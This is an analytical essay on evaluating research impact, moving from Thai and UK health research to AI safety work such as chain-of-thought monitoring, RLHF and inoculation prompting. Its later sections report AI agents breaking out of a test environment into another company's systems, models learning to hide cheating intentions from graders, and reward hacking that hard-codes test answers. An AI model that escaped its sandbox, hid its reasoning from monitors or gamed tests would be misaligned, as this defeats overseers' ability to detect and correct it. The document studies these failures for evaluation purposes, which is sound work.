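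Comparing a programme with its own earlier results is usually safer, as long as the funder asks the same questions after the same interval.

### Evaluating medicines for Thailand's national list

Thailand has a clear policy customer in the committee that maintains its National List of Essential Medicines, which determines what the public insurance schemes pay for. The committee or its working group can ask for an economic evaluation of a medicine before deciding. *Supporting evidence-informed policy* covers all 68 evaluations from 2010 to 2018 that led to a decision. The research team scored each from 0 to 4 in four of the payback categories:

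| Category | What earns a score of 4 | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The committee makes a decision consistent with the study within three years | 3.34 |
| Health sector benefit | The medicine is the first that researchers have evaluated for the condition | 2.54 |
| Capacity building | Several organisations take part and involve both students and practitioners | 1.97 |
| Knowledge | An international journal publishes the study | 1.87 |

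The high policy score is unsurprising, since the customer ordered the research. The low knowledge score mostly reflects where the studies appeared. More than half (38 of 68) appeared only in internal reports, although reviewers had checked them against national guidelines.

The score for health sector benefit is the least convincing, because it measures how new a medicine is rather than whether patients benefit from it. The committee rejected 47 of the 68 medicines. A rejected medicine could still score 4 if it was the first evaluated for a condition, even though no patient received it through the public schemes as a result.

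For the economic category, the team calculated each medicine's net monetary benefit. This is the value of the extra QALYs it would provide, at 160,000 baht (about $5,100) each, minus its extra cost. A medicine that provided one extra QALY for an extra 200,000 baht would have a net benefit of −40,000 baht.

Twelve of the 21 approved medicines had a negative net benefit. The committee recorded another reason for approving each one, such as the severity or rarity of the disease or the lack of an alternative. All three approved medicines for rare diseases were among the twelve. An assessor who treated these approvals as failures to use research would misunderstand what the committee was trying to do.

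The number of decisions "consistent with the study" also depends on how that phrase is defined. By the scores, at least 61 of the 68 decisions (90%) were consistent. But only 49 (72%) agree with the net benefit calculation, because the committee also rejected seven medicines that appeared to be good value. A funder should check both measures before claiming that its research determined what the committee did.

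The team estimated that not paying for the 47 rejected medicines had a net benefit of $5.7 billion if every eligible patient would otherwise have received them, and $1.4 billion if a quarter would have. Nobody knows how many patients would have received the medicines, so neither figure is an observed saving.

The study recommends giving researchers more time and encouraging them to work with other institutions and involve trainees. It reports no changes to how the committee commissions research. Its data end in 2018, although the threshold of 160,000 baht is still in use.

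### Does rewarding impact distort research?

Researchers may avoid some kinds of work if their next grant depends on the impact of their last one. Under the Thai scoring system, for example, a study can score no more than 2 for policy if the committee reaches a different decision, however good the research is. Researchers who needed a high score would have a reason to produce results that the committee was likely to accept. There is no evidence that Thai researchers did this, and the team scored the studies only after the committee had made its decisions.

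This kind of reward could hurt basic research the most. If Asthma UK had renewed funding only for projects that had already influenced policy, it would have dropped 87% of those in its survey. Project Retrosight found that clinical projects had more impact beyond academia than basic ones. Yet some of Asthma UK's most valuable work started in the laboratory. Tim Williams, one of the charity's two professors, led the discovery of eotaxin, a protein that attracts a type of white blood cell important in asthma. Other papers have cited the main article more than 600 times, and the work led to patents and much further research.

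Supporters of the framework can reply that it gives credit for knowledge and better-aimed research as well as for changes in policy. Hanney and colleagues also say that funders should support a variety of research, and Asthma UK reached the same conclusion. This reply is good if a funder decides in advance how much to spend on basic research and compares basic projects only with each other, but weaker if all projects compete for the same money and the funder adds up their scores.

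Powerful groups may resist the findings of politically awkward research. One of Guthrie and colleagues' case studies covers a trial of newer antipsychotic drugs for severe schizophrenia, whose results contradicted what many people expected. One of its researchers said that the field took about two years to accept the findings, and that the pharmaceutical industry had "kind of ostracised" him in the meantime. A trial of a method for repairing swollen arteries confirmed expectations, which made its findings easier to adopt. An early assessment would probably favour the artery trial even if the schizophrenia trial was more useful to patients.

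However, the English programme has not avoided controversial subjects. It funded a trial comparing the eye drugs Avastin and Lucentis while members of Parliament were debating the difference in price. Guthrie and colleagues argue that such studies can have a large effect on practice because they challenge what people believe. They also warn the programme not to assume that an impact is important just because it is easy to demonstrate. Their proposal to spend dissemination money on findings that face opposition would also help, by giving extra support to the research that most needs it.

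Studies that find no reason to change anything are harder to assess. Two of the 12 English case studies supported existing practice, including one that tested softened water for eczema. Assessors can easily undervalue such studies, as happened in the programme's first survey, and Guthrie and colleagues recommend research on how to measure their impact. Until someone finds a good method, assessors can at least record what decision a study was meant to inform and what might have happened if it had found the opposite.

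Relying on requests from policy customers could leave out awkward questions, because officials are unlikely to ask for research that might embarrass them. The English programme partly guards against this with researcher-led funding, which lets researchers propose their own topics. It introduced this funding partly because researchers had been reluctant to share their best ideas when another team might win the contract. The programme still judges whether each topic matters to the NHS, so reviewers must be willing to support unwelcome questions.

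The effect on incentives is a reasonable worry, but the assessments in this section cannot show how large it is. They looked at what research had achieved, not at how researchers chose their next project.

Rewarding individual researchers for the impact they report could also make their reports less reliable. The Asthma UK paper says that researchers do not routinely exaggerate their impact, at least where there is no clear link between their answers and future funding. A funder that creates such a link can no longer rely on that finding. It would be safer to use the surveys to compare types of funding, as Asthma UK did, and to have someone independent check any claim that will affect a particular researcher's grant.

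## Adapting the framework to AI safety research

AI safety research aims to prevent AI systems from causing harm, whether through misuse or by acting in ways their developers did not intend. Universities, non-profits and the companies that build the systems all do it. The largest branches are interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model; red-teaming, which attacks a model to find its weaknesses; and alignment training, which tries to make a model behave as its developer intends. Together they account for 72% of the 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025 examined in *Whose Safety?* (2026), a comparison of AI safety and AI ethics research.

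AI safety research should be easier to trace than medical research in one respect, because only a few companies train the most capable models, whereas thousands of doctors might adopt a treatment. But those companies keep most of the relevant records private.

### Redrawing the stages

The payback framework's stages carry over with new contents:

| Step | In AI safety research | Records that could answer |
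|---|---|---|
| Stage 0: topic identification | Someone notices a risk, or a weakness in an existing safeguard | Research agendas; incident reports |
| Interface A: project specification and selection | A funder or company decides to support the work | Grant decisions; internal plans |
| Stage 1: inputs | Money, staff, computing power and access to models | Grants; acknowledgements; access agreements |
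| Stage 2: research process | Researchers run experiments, perhaps with a developer's help | Code history; project notes |
| Stage 3: primary outputs | Papers, code, evaluations and trained researchers | Publication lists; code repositories |
| Interface B: dissemination | Findings reach developers and regulators, often through blog posts or a change of job | Talks; staff moves; interviews |
| Stage 4: secondary outputs | Developers' training decisions, safety frameworks, standards and laws | Dated copies of each document |
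| Stage 5: adoption | A developer uses the method in production training or in a deployed safeguard | System cards; training records; outside assessments |
| Stage 6: final outcomes | Less harm in use | Tests with and without the safeguard; incident rates |

The early rows work much as they do for a clinical trial. An agenda such as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the assessor a dated list of what other people already thought important. Access to models matters more than any equivalent input in health research, because some experiments need a very capable model. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* uses a language model and a written rubric to rate 477 papers and blog posts by how much their main result depended on access to such a model. An assessor should at least record which models the team could use.

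Evaluations are harder to place. A set of tests for deception is a primary output when researchers publish it. A developer's decision to run those tests before each release is a secondary output, because a test result protects nobody until someone acts on it. OpenAI acted on test results in September 2026, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests, according to press interviews cited in thezvi's newsletter post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The cancellation is best treated as adoption, since it changed what reached users.

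The five payback categories need less change. Knowledge now includes code and evaluations, while research targeting and capacity building stays the same. Policy and product development covers the secondary outputs in the table. Health and health sector benefits become safety benefits, meaning fewer or less serious harms to users and other people. The counterpart of a more efficient health service is cheaper or more reliable oversight, such as a monitor that catches as many failures with half the human reviewers. Broader economic benefits include losses that businesses avoid and income from systems that customers trust. Assessors need to count that income carefully, because some of it comes from making models more capable.

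### Laboratory, evaluation, training and deployment

Suppose a team publishes a method for making models less deceptive, with laboratory results. A developer might use the team's tests to evaluate its own model, apply the method when training a model for release, or build the method into a safeguard that runs while people use the model. A claim that the developer "uses" the research could mean any of these, and each needs its own evidence.

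Anthropic, for example, describes an experiment in which AI agents developed ways to reduce alignment failures. The best method against deception made a model safer on benchmarks without reducing its capability, and it also worked on a model 4.5 times larger. This is good laboratory evidence, but it does not show that Anthropic has used the method to train any released model.

As an example of research used in evaluation, OpenAI has published tests of how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning. It has added the results to the system cards of several existing models, which are reports describing each model's testing, safeguards and known failures. The system cards show that OpenAI ran the tests on these models, but not that the tests made the models safer.

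A system card can also confirm use in training, as when OpenAI reported that o3 and o4-mini apply its safety policies through a training method called deliberative alignment. Assessments of deployment should separate internal from external use, because a safeguard that covers only employees does not yet protect customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) distinguishes research, internal deployment to employees and external deployment to the public, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

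### Grading the evidence

An assessor can give each step one of three grades.

| Grade | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed by the authors | The researchers say that someone used their work | Whether the supposed user agrees |
| Confirmed by the adopter | The developer or regulator names the work and describes the use | Whether the use made any difference |
| Supported by a published comparison | Someone publishes results with and without the method | Whether the effect is the same in ordinary use |

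Each grade applies to a single step rather than the whole project, because a method can have an excellent laboratory comparison and no evidence of use in training. A comparison is not always better than a confirmation, because they answer different questions. A developer's statement can establish that it used a method, while a university's experiment can show that the method works. For stages 5 and 6, the assessor needs both kinds of evidence.

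Comparisons are common in the laboratory but scarce at later stages. *Whose Safety?* found that only 0.8% of the safety papers (about 17) draw on deployed systems and 0.4% (about 9) audit one. Nearly all the papers appeared at conferences on machine learning or language processing, so the count would miss system cards and many company reports. Adopters' statements provide some of the missing evidence for frameworks and training, but there is very little evidence of any grade for less harm in use.

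Published comparisons can also be less informative than they look. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports on attempts to extract a model's hidden reasoning, which a rival could use to train a model without the same protections. Attacks succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. Because both the model and the safeguards changed, OpenAI would have to publish results for the old model with the new safeguards, or for the new model with the old ones, to separate their effects.

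### A stated practice: keeping graders away from the chain of thought

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, an automated grader (often another AI model) scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored highly. Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer, and it can reveal that a model is about to cheat. But if the grader also reads the reasoning and marks it down for bad intentions, the model may learn to cheat without stating its intentions. *The Most Forbidden Technique*, by thezvi, quotes a 2025 OpenAI paper that reported this danger and recommended against putting strong training pressure on the chain of thought.

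On 28 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they include a rule that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. The rule fits the earlier research and comes from the company that would apply it, so an assessor could record it at stage 4 as a training decision that the adopter has confirmed.

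A rule against grading chains of thought does not justify an entry at stage 5 on its own, because a developer can break it without noticing. OpenAI already had such a rule when it found that graders had seen chains of thought during some of the training of several models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. According to Redwood Research's outside assessment of OpenAI's disclosure, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, OpenAI discovered the mistake by building an automatic check and running it on past training. Anthropic has made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward process and affected three models before anyone noticed.

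OpenAI also tested whether its mistake had mattered by repeating the training of GPT-5.4 Instant. It found no effect on the model's monitorability score, which measures how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour. Such comparisons are rare for production training. OpenAI did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research's reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusion that the damage was probably small.

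He also explained how the score could miss a serious effect. The faulty grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training attempts. If the model had mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of those and been penalized each time, the penalties would have affected only 15 in every million training attempts. The model might still have learned not to mention the goal, while its average score stayed the same.

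An assessor should therefore record the rule, whether training followed it, and its effect as separate entries. Here OpenAI has confirmed the rule and admitted breaking its earlier policy, and a comparison exists for one model.

### When the researcher and the adopter share an employer

The Scottish panel that relied on the stroke trial had no stake in the trial's reputation. At an AI company, the people who publish a method may be colleagues of the people who train the models, and their employer benefits if both look careful. In that case, the adopter's confirmation adds little to the researchers' own claim. The company may also have used the method before publishing it, in which case the paper did not cause the adoption.

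The best amendment is to record who made each claim and where they work, and to treat a company's statement about its own research as an author's claim until someone outside the company has checked it. This would lower the grades of deliberative alignment and the grader rule. It seems harsh on a company that is telling the truth, but the assessor can keep the statement and raise the grade once the check confirms it.

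Use of research by a different organisation should be recorded separately. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed responsible scaling policies, under which a developer commits to stronger safeguards as its models reach certain capability levels. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists METR's proposal among its sources, along with standards and laws. Such a citation is better evidence of impact than a company's praise for its own paper.

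METR (2025) compared the safety policies of 12 companies, including nine that were not in its 2024 analysis, and looked for shared components such as capability thresholds. A comparison like this can show how widely an idea has spread but not why, since the companies may have copied each other or responded to governments. METR also has an interest in the success of its own proposal.

### Undisclosed training methods

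Outsiders can easily find out whether a hospital has opened a stroke unit, but they can't tell whether an AI developer uses a particular training method unless the developer describes it. Brundage et al. (2026) conclude that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate. Deployment is no easier to study because companies keep the data they collect from monitoring their models private. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) points out that disclosing this data might expose them to legal liability.

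Even a fairly open disclosure can omit a number that a reviewer needs. Redwood Research's reviewer could not tell whether a very weak training pressure might have changed GPT-5.4 Thinking, because OpenAI treats the scale of its reinforcement learning as commercially sensitive.

An assessor should therefore record one of three answers for each method: used, not used or undisclosed. Suppose a funder asks a developer about 20 methods, and the developer confirms using six, denies using four and will not discuss the rest. The adoption rate is between 30% and 80%. Reporting only the confirmed 30% would treat secrecy about the other ten methods as evidence that the research had failed.

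Inside access could narrow that range. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, which thezvi describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, will see relevant training data and records of changes made during training. It may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so. A payback assessor could similarly ask for a signed answer about whether a named method was used in a named model, and for permission to list the questions that the company declined.

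These terms improve on METR and Redwood Research's pilot review at OpenAI in July and August 2026. The evaluators in that review agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose redactions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. But thezvi notes that none of the new assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, and three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired argue that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. Access on these terms would support a claim about a particular method better than a claim that the company keeps its promises.

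Developers sometimes revise their public safety frameworks without disclosing the changes, a practice that *Silent Revision* (2026) examines. An assessor should therefore save a dated copy of every version.

### Lags of months

The treatments and policies that Hanney and colleagues traced took 18 to 49 years to go from discovery to widespread use. In AI, the whole sequence can take less than a year and may happen out of order. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that appeared when employees used a model built for long tasks. The company paused access, built new evaluations and monitoring based on those failures, and restored limited access before it published the account, so the lag from publication to adoption was negative.

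Adoption can also end quickly. A hospital may follow a good guideline for decades, but a developer can drop a method when it trains its next model, or the method can stop working. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. Part of the evidence is that better models can do more reasoning without writing it down. The rule about graders could therefore protect people less each year, even if it is sound and widely adopted.

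Each adoption entry should name the model version and the dates the use began and ended. The assessor should check again after each major release instead of waiting for one date by which all the benefits will have appeared. As in medicine, the same interval will not suit all research, because theoretical work and some interpretability research may need many years to produce benefits.

Outside reports are also delayed. METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July and published their summary on 22 October. OpenAI had been expanding the system while they worked, so it had already changed by the time the summary came out.

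### Capability gains from safety work

AI safety research can add to the danger it is meant to reduce, by helping to make a system more powerful or leading a company to release it sooner, whereas a better stroke unit does not make strokes more dangerous. *What just happened?* argues that the distinction between alignment research and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning, and that a practical style of alignment work helped the three leading companies to push ahead in the name of safety. The original framework would count much of this as payback, because it treats new products and commercial income as benefits.

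Suppose a method halves the chance of a serious error in each task, and customers respond by giving the model three times as many tasks. Serious errors then rise by 50%. The customers may well be better off, because they get far more work done, but the final outcome is not less harm. If they would have tripled their use anyway, the method deserves credit for halving the errors. The assessment therefore depends on how much customers would have used the model without the method, which safety benchmarks cannot measure.

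The assessor should add a column for capability beside the columns for benefit and harm. This column would record changes in capability test scores, the cost of running the model, and how soon or how widely the developer released it. Some of these data already exist, since Anthropic reported capability as well as safety in its experiment with AI agents. The assessor should keep capability gains, like harms, separate from safety benefits because readers disagree about whether faster progress in AI is good.

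### Harms that did not happen

Successful safety research often prevents harm, which is hard to measure because nothing happens. Medicine has the same difficulty, but the stroke trial could compare death rates because strokes are common. The worst AI failures may be so rare that comparing outcomes would not reveal a change until it was too late to be useful.

A developer can test the same model with and without a safeguard. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* reports that outside organisations did this for cybersecurity and biosafety. If a model completed 40 of 100 dangerous requests without the safeguard and 2 with it, the safeguard would have stopped 38. To estimate the harm avoided, an assessor would also need to estimate how many people make such requests, how many of them could have done damage, and how many would switch to another model. The assessor should give a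 range and explain which of these figures are guesses.

Another option is to replay a past incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI later ran its expanded monitoring on the recorded activity, the alert came more than 30 hours before the breach. This is reasonable evidence that staff would have had time to stop the attack, but weaker evidence about the next attack, because OpenAI improved the monitoring after learning from this one.

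Some avoided harms will stay unknown. Nobody can say what GPT-6.1 Astra would have done if OpenAI had released it. The assessor can record that test results led OpenAI to cancel the model, but should not invent a figure for the accidents prevented.

### Why incident counts mislead

A funder might hope to avoid all this by counting AI incidents each year. But the count depends on how much people use AI, how often something goes wrong and how many failures anyone notices. In this invented example, all three change at once:

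| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks given to AI agents | 10 million | 50 million |
| Harmful failures per million tasks | 20 | 8 |
| Total harmful failures | 200 | 400 |
| Share of failures that monitors detect | 30% | 75% |
| Recorded incidents | 60 | 300 |
| Recorded incidents per million tasks | 6 | 6 |

Recorded incidents rise fivefold, although each task has become 60% less likely to go wrong. Dividing by the number of tasks helps, but the recorded rate still does not improve because the monitors now catch a larger share of failures. It would be wrong to claim that harm has fallen, since the total number of failures has doubled.

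Detection may have improved. According to *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI now monitors its most advanced models in most internal and external deployments, which should catch failures that it would previously have missed. Planting known failures is one way to estimate the detection rate. If monitors find 15 of 20, the rate is about 75%, and 300 recorded incidents suggest about 400 real ones. Planted failures may be easier to spot than real ones, so the actual number of incidents could be higher.

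The comparison gets even harder as models become more capable. An agent that works alone for a day has more chances to go wrong than one that answers a question, and a single failure may do more damage. So an assessor should group incidents by severity and type of task. Running old and new models on the same fixed tasks also helps because it holds use constant, but it leaves out tasks that only the new model can do.

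### What existing evaluations cover

A search for payback studies of AI safety research found none. The closest equivalents are evaluations of training programmes, particularly those of MATS, a fellowship that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors. In a recruiting notice for its 2026 summer programme, MATS reports that it has supported more than 450 researchers and that 80% of those who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security.

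Some MATS scholars would have done alignment research anyway. In the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, 24% of scholars said they might otherwise have spent that winter doing independent alignment research without a mentor, and 13% said they might have done so with one. Scholars could choose more than one answer, so between 24% and 37% might have been doing alignment research without the programme. For these scholars, the benefit of MATS is better or faster work rather than an additional researcher.

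Later surveys asked alumni how the programme had affected their publications. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 10% of alumni said that the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. Only 8% thought it had made their publication's quality "much higher". These questions are useful for a payback assessment because they measure the programme's contribution without requiring anyone to credit it with the whole result.

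The answers still come from people who chose to reply. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, which analyses a 2025 survey with 123 respondents, warns that engaged and successful alumni are heavily over-represented, and that respondents' views on what MATS caused are not a controlled estimate of its effect. The programme could learn more by contacting a random sample of alumni who did not reply, as well as applicants it narrowly rejected.

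Other evaluators have estimated the cost-effectiveness of student programmes and workshops in quality-adjusted research years, giving less weight to research that starts later. This makes programmes easier to compare, but a research year is an input, and it does not improve safety until the research leads to results.

These evaluations mainly cover research targeting and capacity building, with some evidence on knowledge. They provide little evidence on policy and product development, and none on safety or economic benefits. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* quotes an alumnus who wrote that "Apollo Research would counterfactually not exist without MATS", and Apollo is now one of the outside assessors at OpenAI. An evaluator could go further by tracing the effects of the fellowship to the new organisation, then to its findings and any change OpenAI makes to its training, grading each step separately.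 So far, the link between MATS and Apollo rests on one person's opinion, and Apollo had not yet written its two reports when OpenAI announced the agreements.

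## Tracing safety papers into model training and deployment

The evaluations of MATS start with people and stop well before any released model, but an assessor who starts with a paper can sometimes trace its influence further. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems from human preferences, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT five years later. Work on inoculation prompting, Constitutional Classifiers and debate between AI systems is harder to trace beyond the research itself.

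These traces need a fourth entry for a training method, "unverified", in addition to "used", "not used" and "undisclosed". It applies when the developer may have described its use of the method in a document that the assessor has not checked, and it leaves open whether the developer uses the method. Several of the links below are marked "unverified".

### Learning from human preferences

Reinforcement learning trains a system to increase a score, called the reward. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write a rule for calculating it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot scrambling an egg. A crude rule might let the robot earn a high score without doing what its owner wants. The paper links this problem to the wider worry that AI systems will pursue objectives that differ from ours.

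The method replaces the written rule with human judgement. A person watches two clips of the system at work, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A separate neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and the system trains to get high scores from the reward model. These steps run at the same time, so people keep judging the system's latest behaviour.

The reward model gives each clip a total score, R. It then predicts how likely a person is to prefer clip A to clip B:

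P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

If clip A scores 3 and clip B scores 1, people should choose A about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit people's choices. The team also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, since everyone makes mistakes.

On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match a system with access to the true reward. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. The team also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. For one Atari game, the estimated cost was about $36 for labelling, at the US minimum wage, and about $25 for computing.

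Christiano and colleagues cite many earlier studies on learning from ratings and rankings, and say they follow the same basic approach as two papers by Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014. They say their own contribution is making the approach work on much harder tasks. This helps an assessor because the researchers themselves recorded what people already knew when the project began.

### From the 2017 paper to ChatGPT

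OpenAI later applied the method to GPT-3, a language model that had learned only to predict the next word of a text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, built on two studies from 2019 and 2020 that had already trained language models on human preferences. They hired 40 contractors and trained the model in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
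2. Contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings.
3. The model from the first step trained to get high scores from the reward model.

They called the result InstructGPT. In the main comparison, contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. Larger versions of InstructGPT did better still:

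| Compared with | How often contractors preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with worked examples in the prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 after the first step only | 73% |

The last row is the most useful for attribution because the 73% shows what the second and third steps added. The 85% also includes the benefit of imitating good answers, which does not depend on the 2017 method. The two steps also needed little computing, since training the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of what GPT-3 had needed.

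On 27 January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for customers of its API, through which other businesses use its models. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) calls this the first time the company had applied its alignment research to its product. Fortune (2022) also reported the change, and customers could see which model they were using.

But customers could not see how OpenAI had trained it. According to a footnote to the announcement, the deployed models learned from the same human feedback but by a "similar but slightly different" method. Outside researchers have since suggested that the early deployed versions learned to imitate highly rated answers, without reinforcement learning. If so, human ratings had reached the product by January 2022, but the 2017 method may not have. The version OpenAI deployed in January 2021 had learned only from demonstrations,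 so it should not count.

The link to ChatGPT is firmer. OpenAI (2022) says that it trained ChatGPT with the same methods as InstructGPT, apart from slight differences in data collection, and describes both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. November 2022 is therefore the safest date to give for adoption of the full method, five years and five months after the first paper.

The evidence still comes from the company that did much of the research. Jan Leike is an author of the 2017 paper, the InstructGPT paper and the API announcement, and OpenAI also thanked him in its post about ChatGPT. Under the stricter rule for shared employers, OpenAI's account of its training remains an author's claim until an outsider checks it. The account is probably true, since OpenAI also reported faults that it traced to the training. For example, it said ChatGPT was often too wordy, partly because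 the people ranking its answers preferred long ones.

Developers' methods have changed since then. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* says the company aligns its Claude models with documents that fit its constitution, a written statement of how Claude should behave, and with conversations that show such behaviour. Anthropic found that demonstrations alone were often insufficient and that teaching the reasons behind good behaviour could work better. A longer account of the same work also describes reinforcement learning meant to make Claude harmless. At the time of Claude 4, nearly all of this training used ordinary chats. Adding descriptions of software tools that the task did not require substantially reduced harmful behaviour when the model later worked as an agent.

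Developers clearly still use reinforcement learning, but the reward can now come from automated graders instead of people. The contribution of human comparisons to the latest models from Anthropic or OpenAI is unverified.

### Safety benefit or commercial benefit

People who work on AI safety disagree about whether learning from human preferences mainly made AI safer or mainly made it easier to sell. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) was motivated both by concern about misaligned objectives and by the goal of extending reinforcement learning to many more practical tasks.

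InstructGPT's results are also inconclusive. On tasks that required using only the information provided, such as summarizing, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on a test of common misconceptions. Both are safety benefits, but the results for toxic language were less encouraging. InstructGPT produced about 25% less of it than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, about the same amount without that request, and much more when asked to be toxic. OpenAI acknowledged that a model that is better at following instructions, including harmful instructions, could be easier to misuse.

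InstructGPT's commercial benefit was clear from the start. It already handled about half of the traffic on OpenAI's API before it became the default, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls out new text-generating models that it claims are less toxic*. In the same article, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever said that safer, more aligned models were doing much better in the market. Ouyang and colleagues argued that, for the tasks their customers cared about, spending more on alignment was better value than training a larger model.

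Commercial success can help safety research get used. Developers may refuse to use a method that makes a model worse at other tasks, a drawback researchers call an alignment tax. InstructGPT at first did worse than GPT-3 on several standard language tests. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training into the reinforcement learning recovered most of the loss. Without that fix, the method might not have been deployed.

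Critics are more worried that ChatGPT's success drew money and competitors into AI and left less time to make more powerful systems safe. In their view, if learning from preferences made the chatbot good enough to release, that method is partly responsible. Defenders reply that ChatGPT succeeded because it was free, easy to use and based on a better model, and that training it to imitate good conversations would have worked nearly as well. They also think other companies would soon have adopted the method anyway.

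The disagreement depends on how good ChatGPT would have been with imitation alone. The 73% figure suggests that people would have noticed the difference, but they might still have used the weaker product. Anyone who argues that the method hardly affected ChatGPT's popularity because imitation works nearly as well must also accept that it probably deserves little credit for making ChatGPT's answers safer. Those who consider it essential to the product must accept that it is largely responsible for both the safety benefit and the commercial race.

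Paul Christiano's defence of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) partly avoids this problem because it relies on benefits to later research. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*, a critical review, notes that in 2023 he called the method a "basic solution" that would make it easier to work on harder alignment problems. In the payback framework, this is a claim about research targeting, and it could be true whatever happened to the product.

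An assessor can record both effects. The fall in made-up answers belongs under safety benefits, and the effect on customers and competitors belongs in the capability column. But only the rate of made-up answers fell. ChatGPT brought language models to far more people, so the total number of false answers that people read almost certainly rose.

### Inoculation prompting

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model reward hacking, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can then make a model behave badly in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment.

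Inoculation prompting is meant to prevent this by asking for the bad behaviour during training. A developer might have useful examples of code, some of which cheat on the tests. In Anthropic's summary of the method, the developer adds an instruction such as "hard-code the solution to pass the tests" to the training prompts, so the model learns to cheat when asked. The developer then leaves the instruction out in ordinary use, and the model cheats less than if it had been trained on the same examples without the instruction.

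*Inoculation prompting*, a post introducing the research, offers an explanation. Training changes a model to make the behaviour in the examples more likely. If an instruction already makes the model cheat, training puts less pressure on the model to change how it behaves without that instruction.

Two groups published papers under this name in October 2025. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method in four settings where a model learned from flawed examples. With the method, the model learned less of the undesired behaviour and kept most of the desired skills. Tan and colleagues (2025) found that the method could also be selective. The conference version of their paper describes a model trained on Spanish answers in capital letters. When its training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English.

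The effect depends heavily on the instruction's wording. Wichers and colleagues proposed choosing instructions that strongly bring out the bad behaviour before training, since these should also inoculate best. The correlation between the two was 0.57 for reward hacking and for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), 0.69 for toxic arguments and 0.90 for a misleading pattern in the training data. A developer can therefore try out an instruction before training, but the test is not reliable. A correlation of 0.57 explains only about a third of the variation, and three instructions that produced a lot of sycophancy worked poorly as inoculations.

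Tan and colleagues found that one word in an instruction could change how well it prevented emergent misalignment when they trained models on insecure code. Instructions that mentioned "malice" prevented it almost completely, whereas those that mentioned being "evil" were somewhat less effective.

Anthropic followed in November 2025 with *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*, a research note by one of the people who introduced the method, says the study showed that inoculation can prevent misalignment from reward hacking that arises naturally. This is a stronger test than the October experiments with flawed examples, because the model finds the cheats itself.

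The study's title mentions production, but an assessor could record adoption only if Anthropic named a released Claude model it had trained with inoculation prompts. That link is unverified, so the assessor can confirm the research but not its use in a released model.

### What inoculation leaves behind

Inoculation makes bad behaviour less common in ordinary use but does not remove it from the model. Tan and colleagues could bring the behaviour back fairly easily by changing a trained model's instructions. Even telling a model "You write secure code" could produce the broader misalignment that came from training on insecure code.

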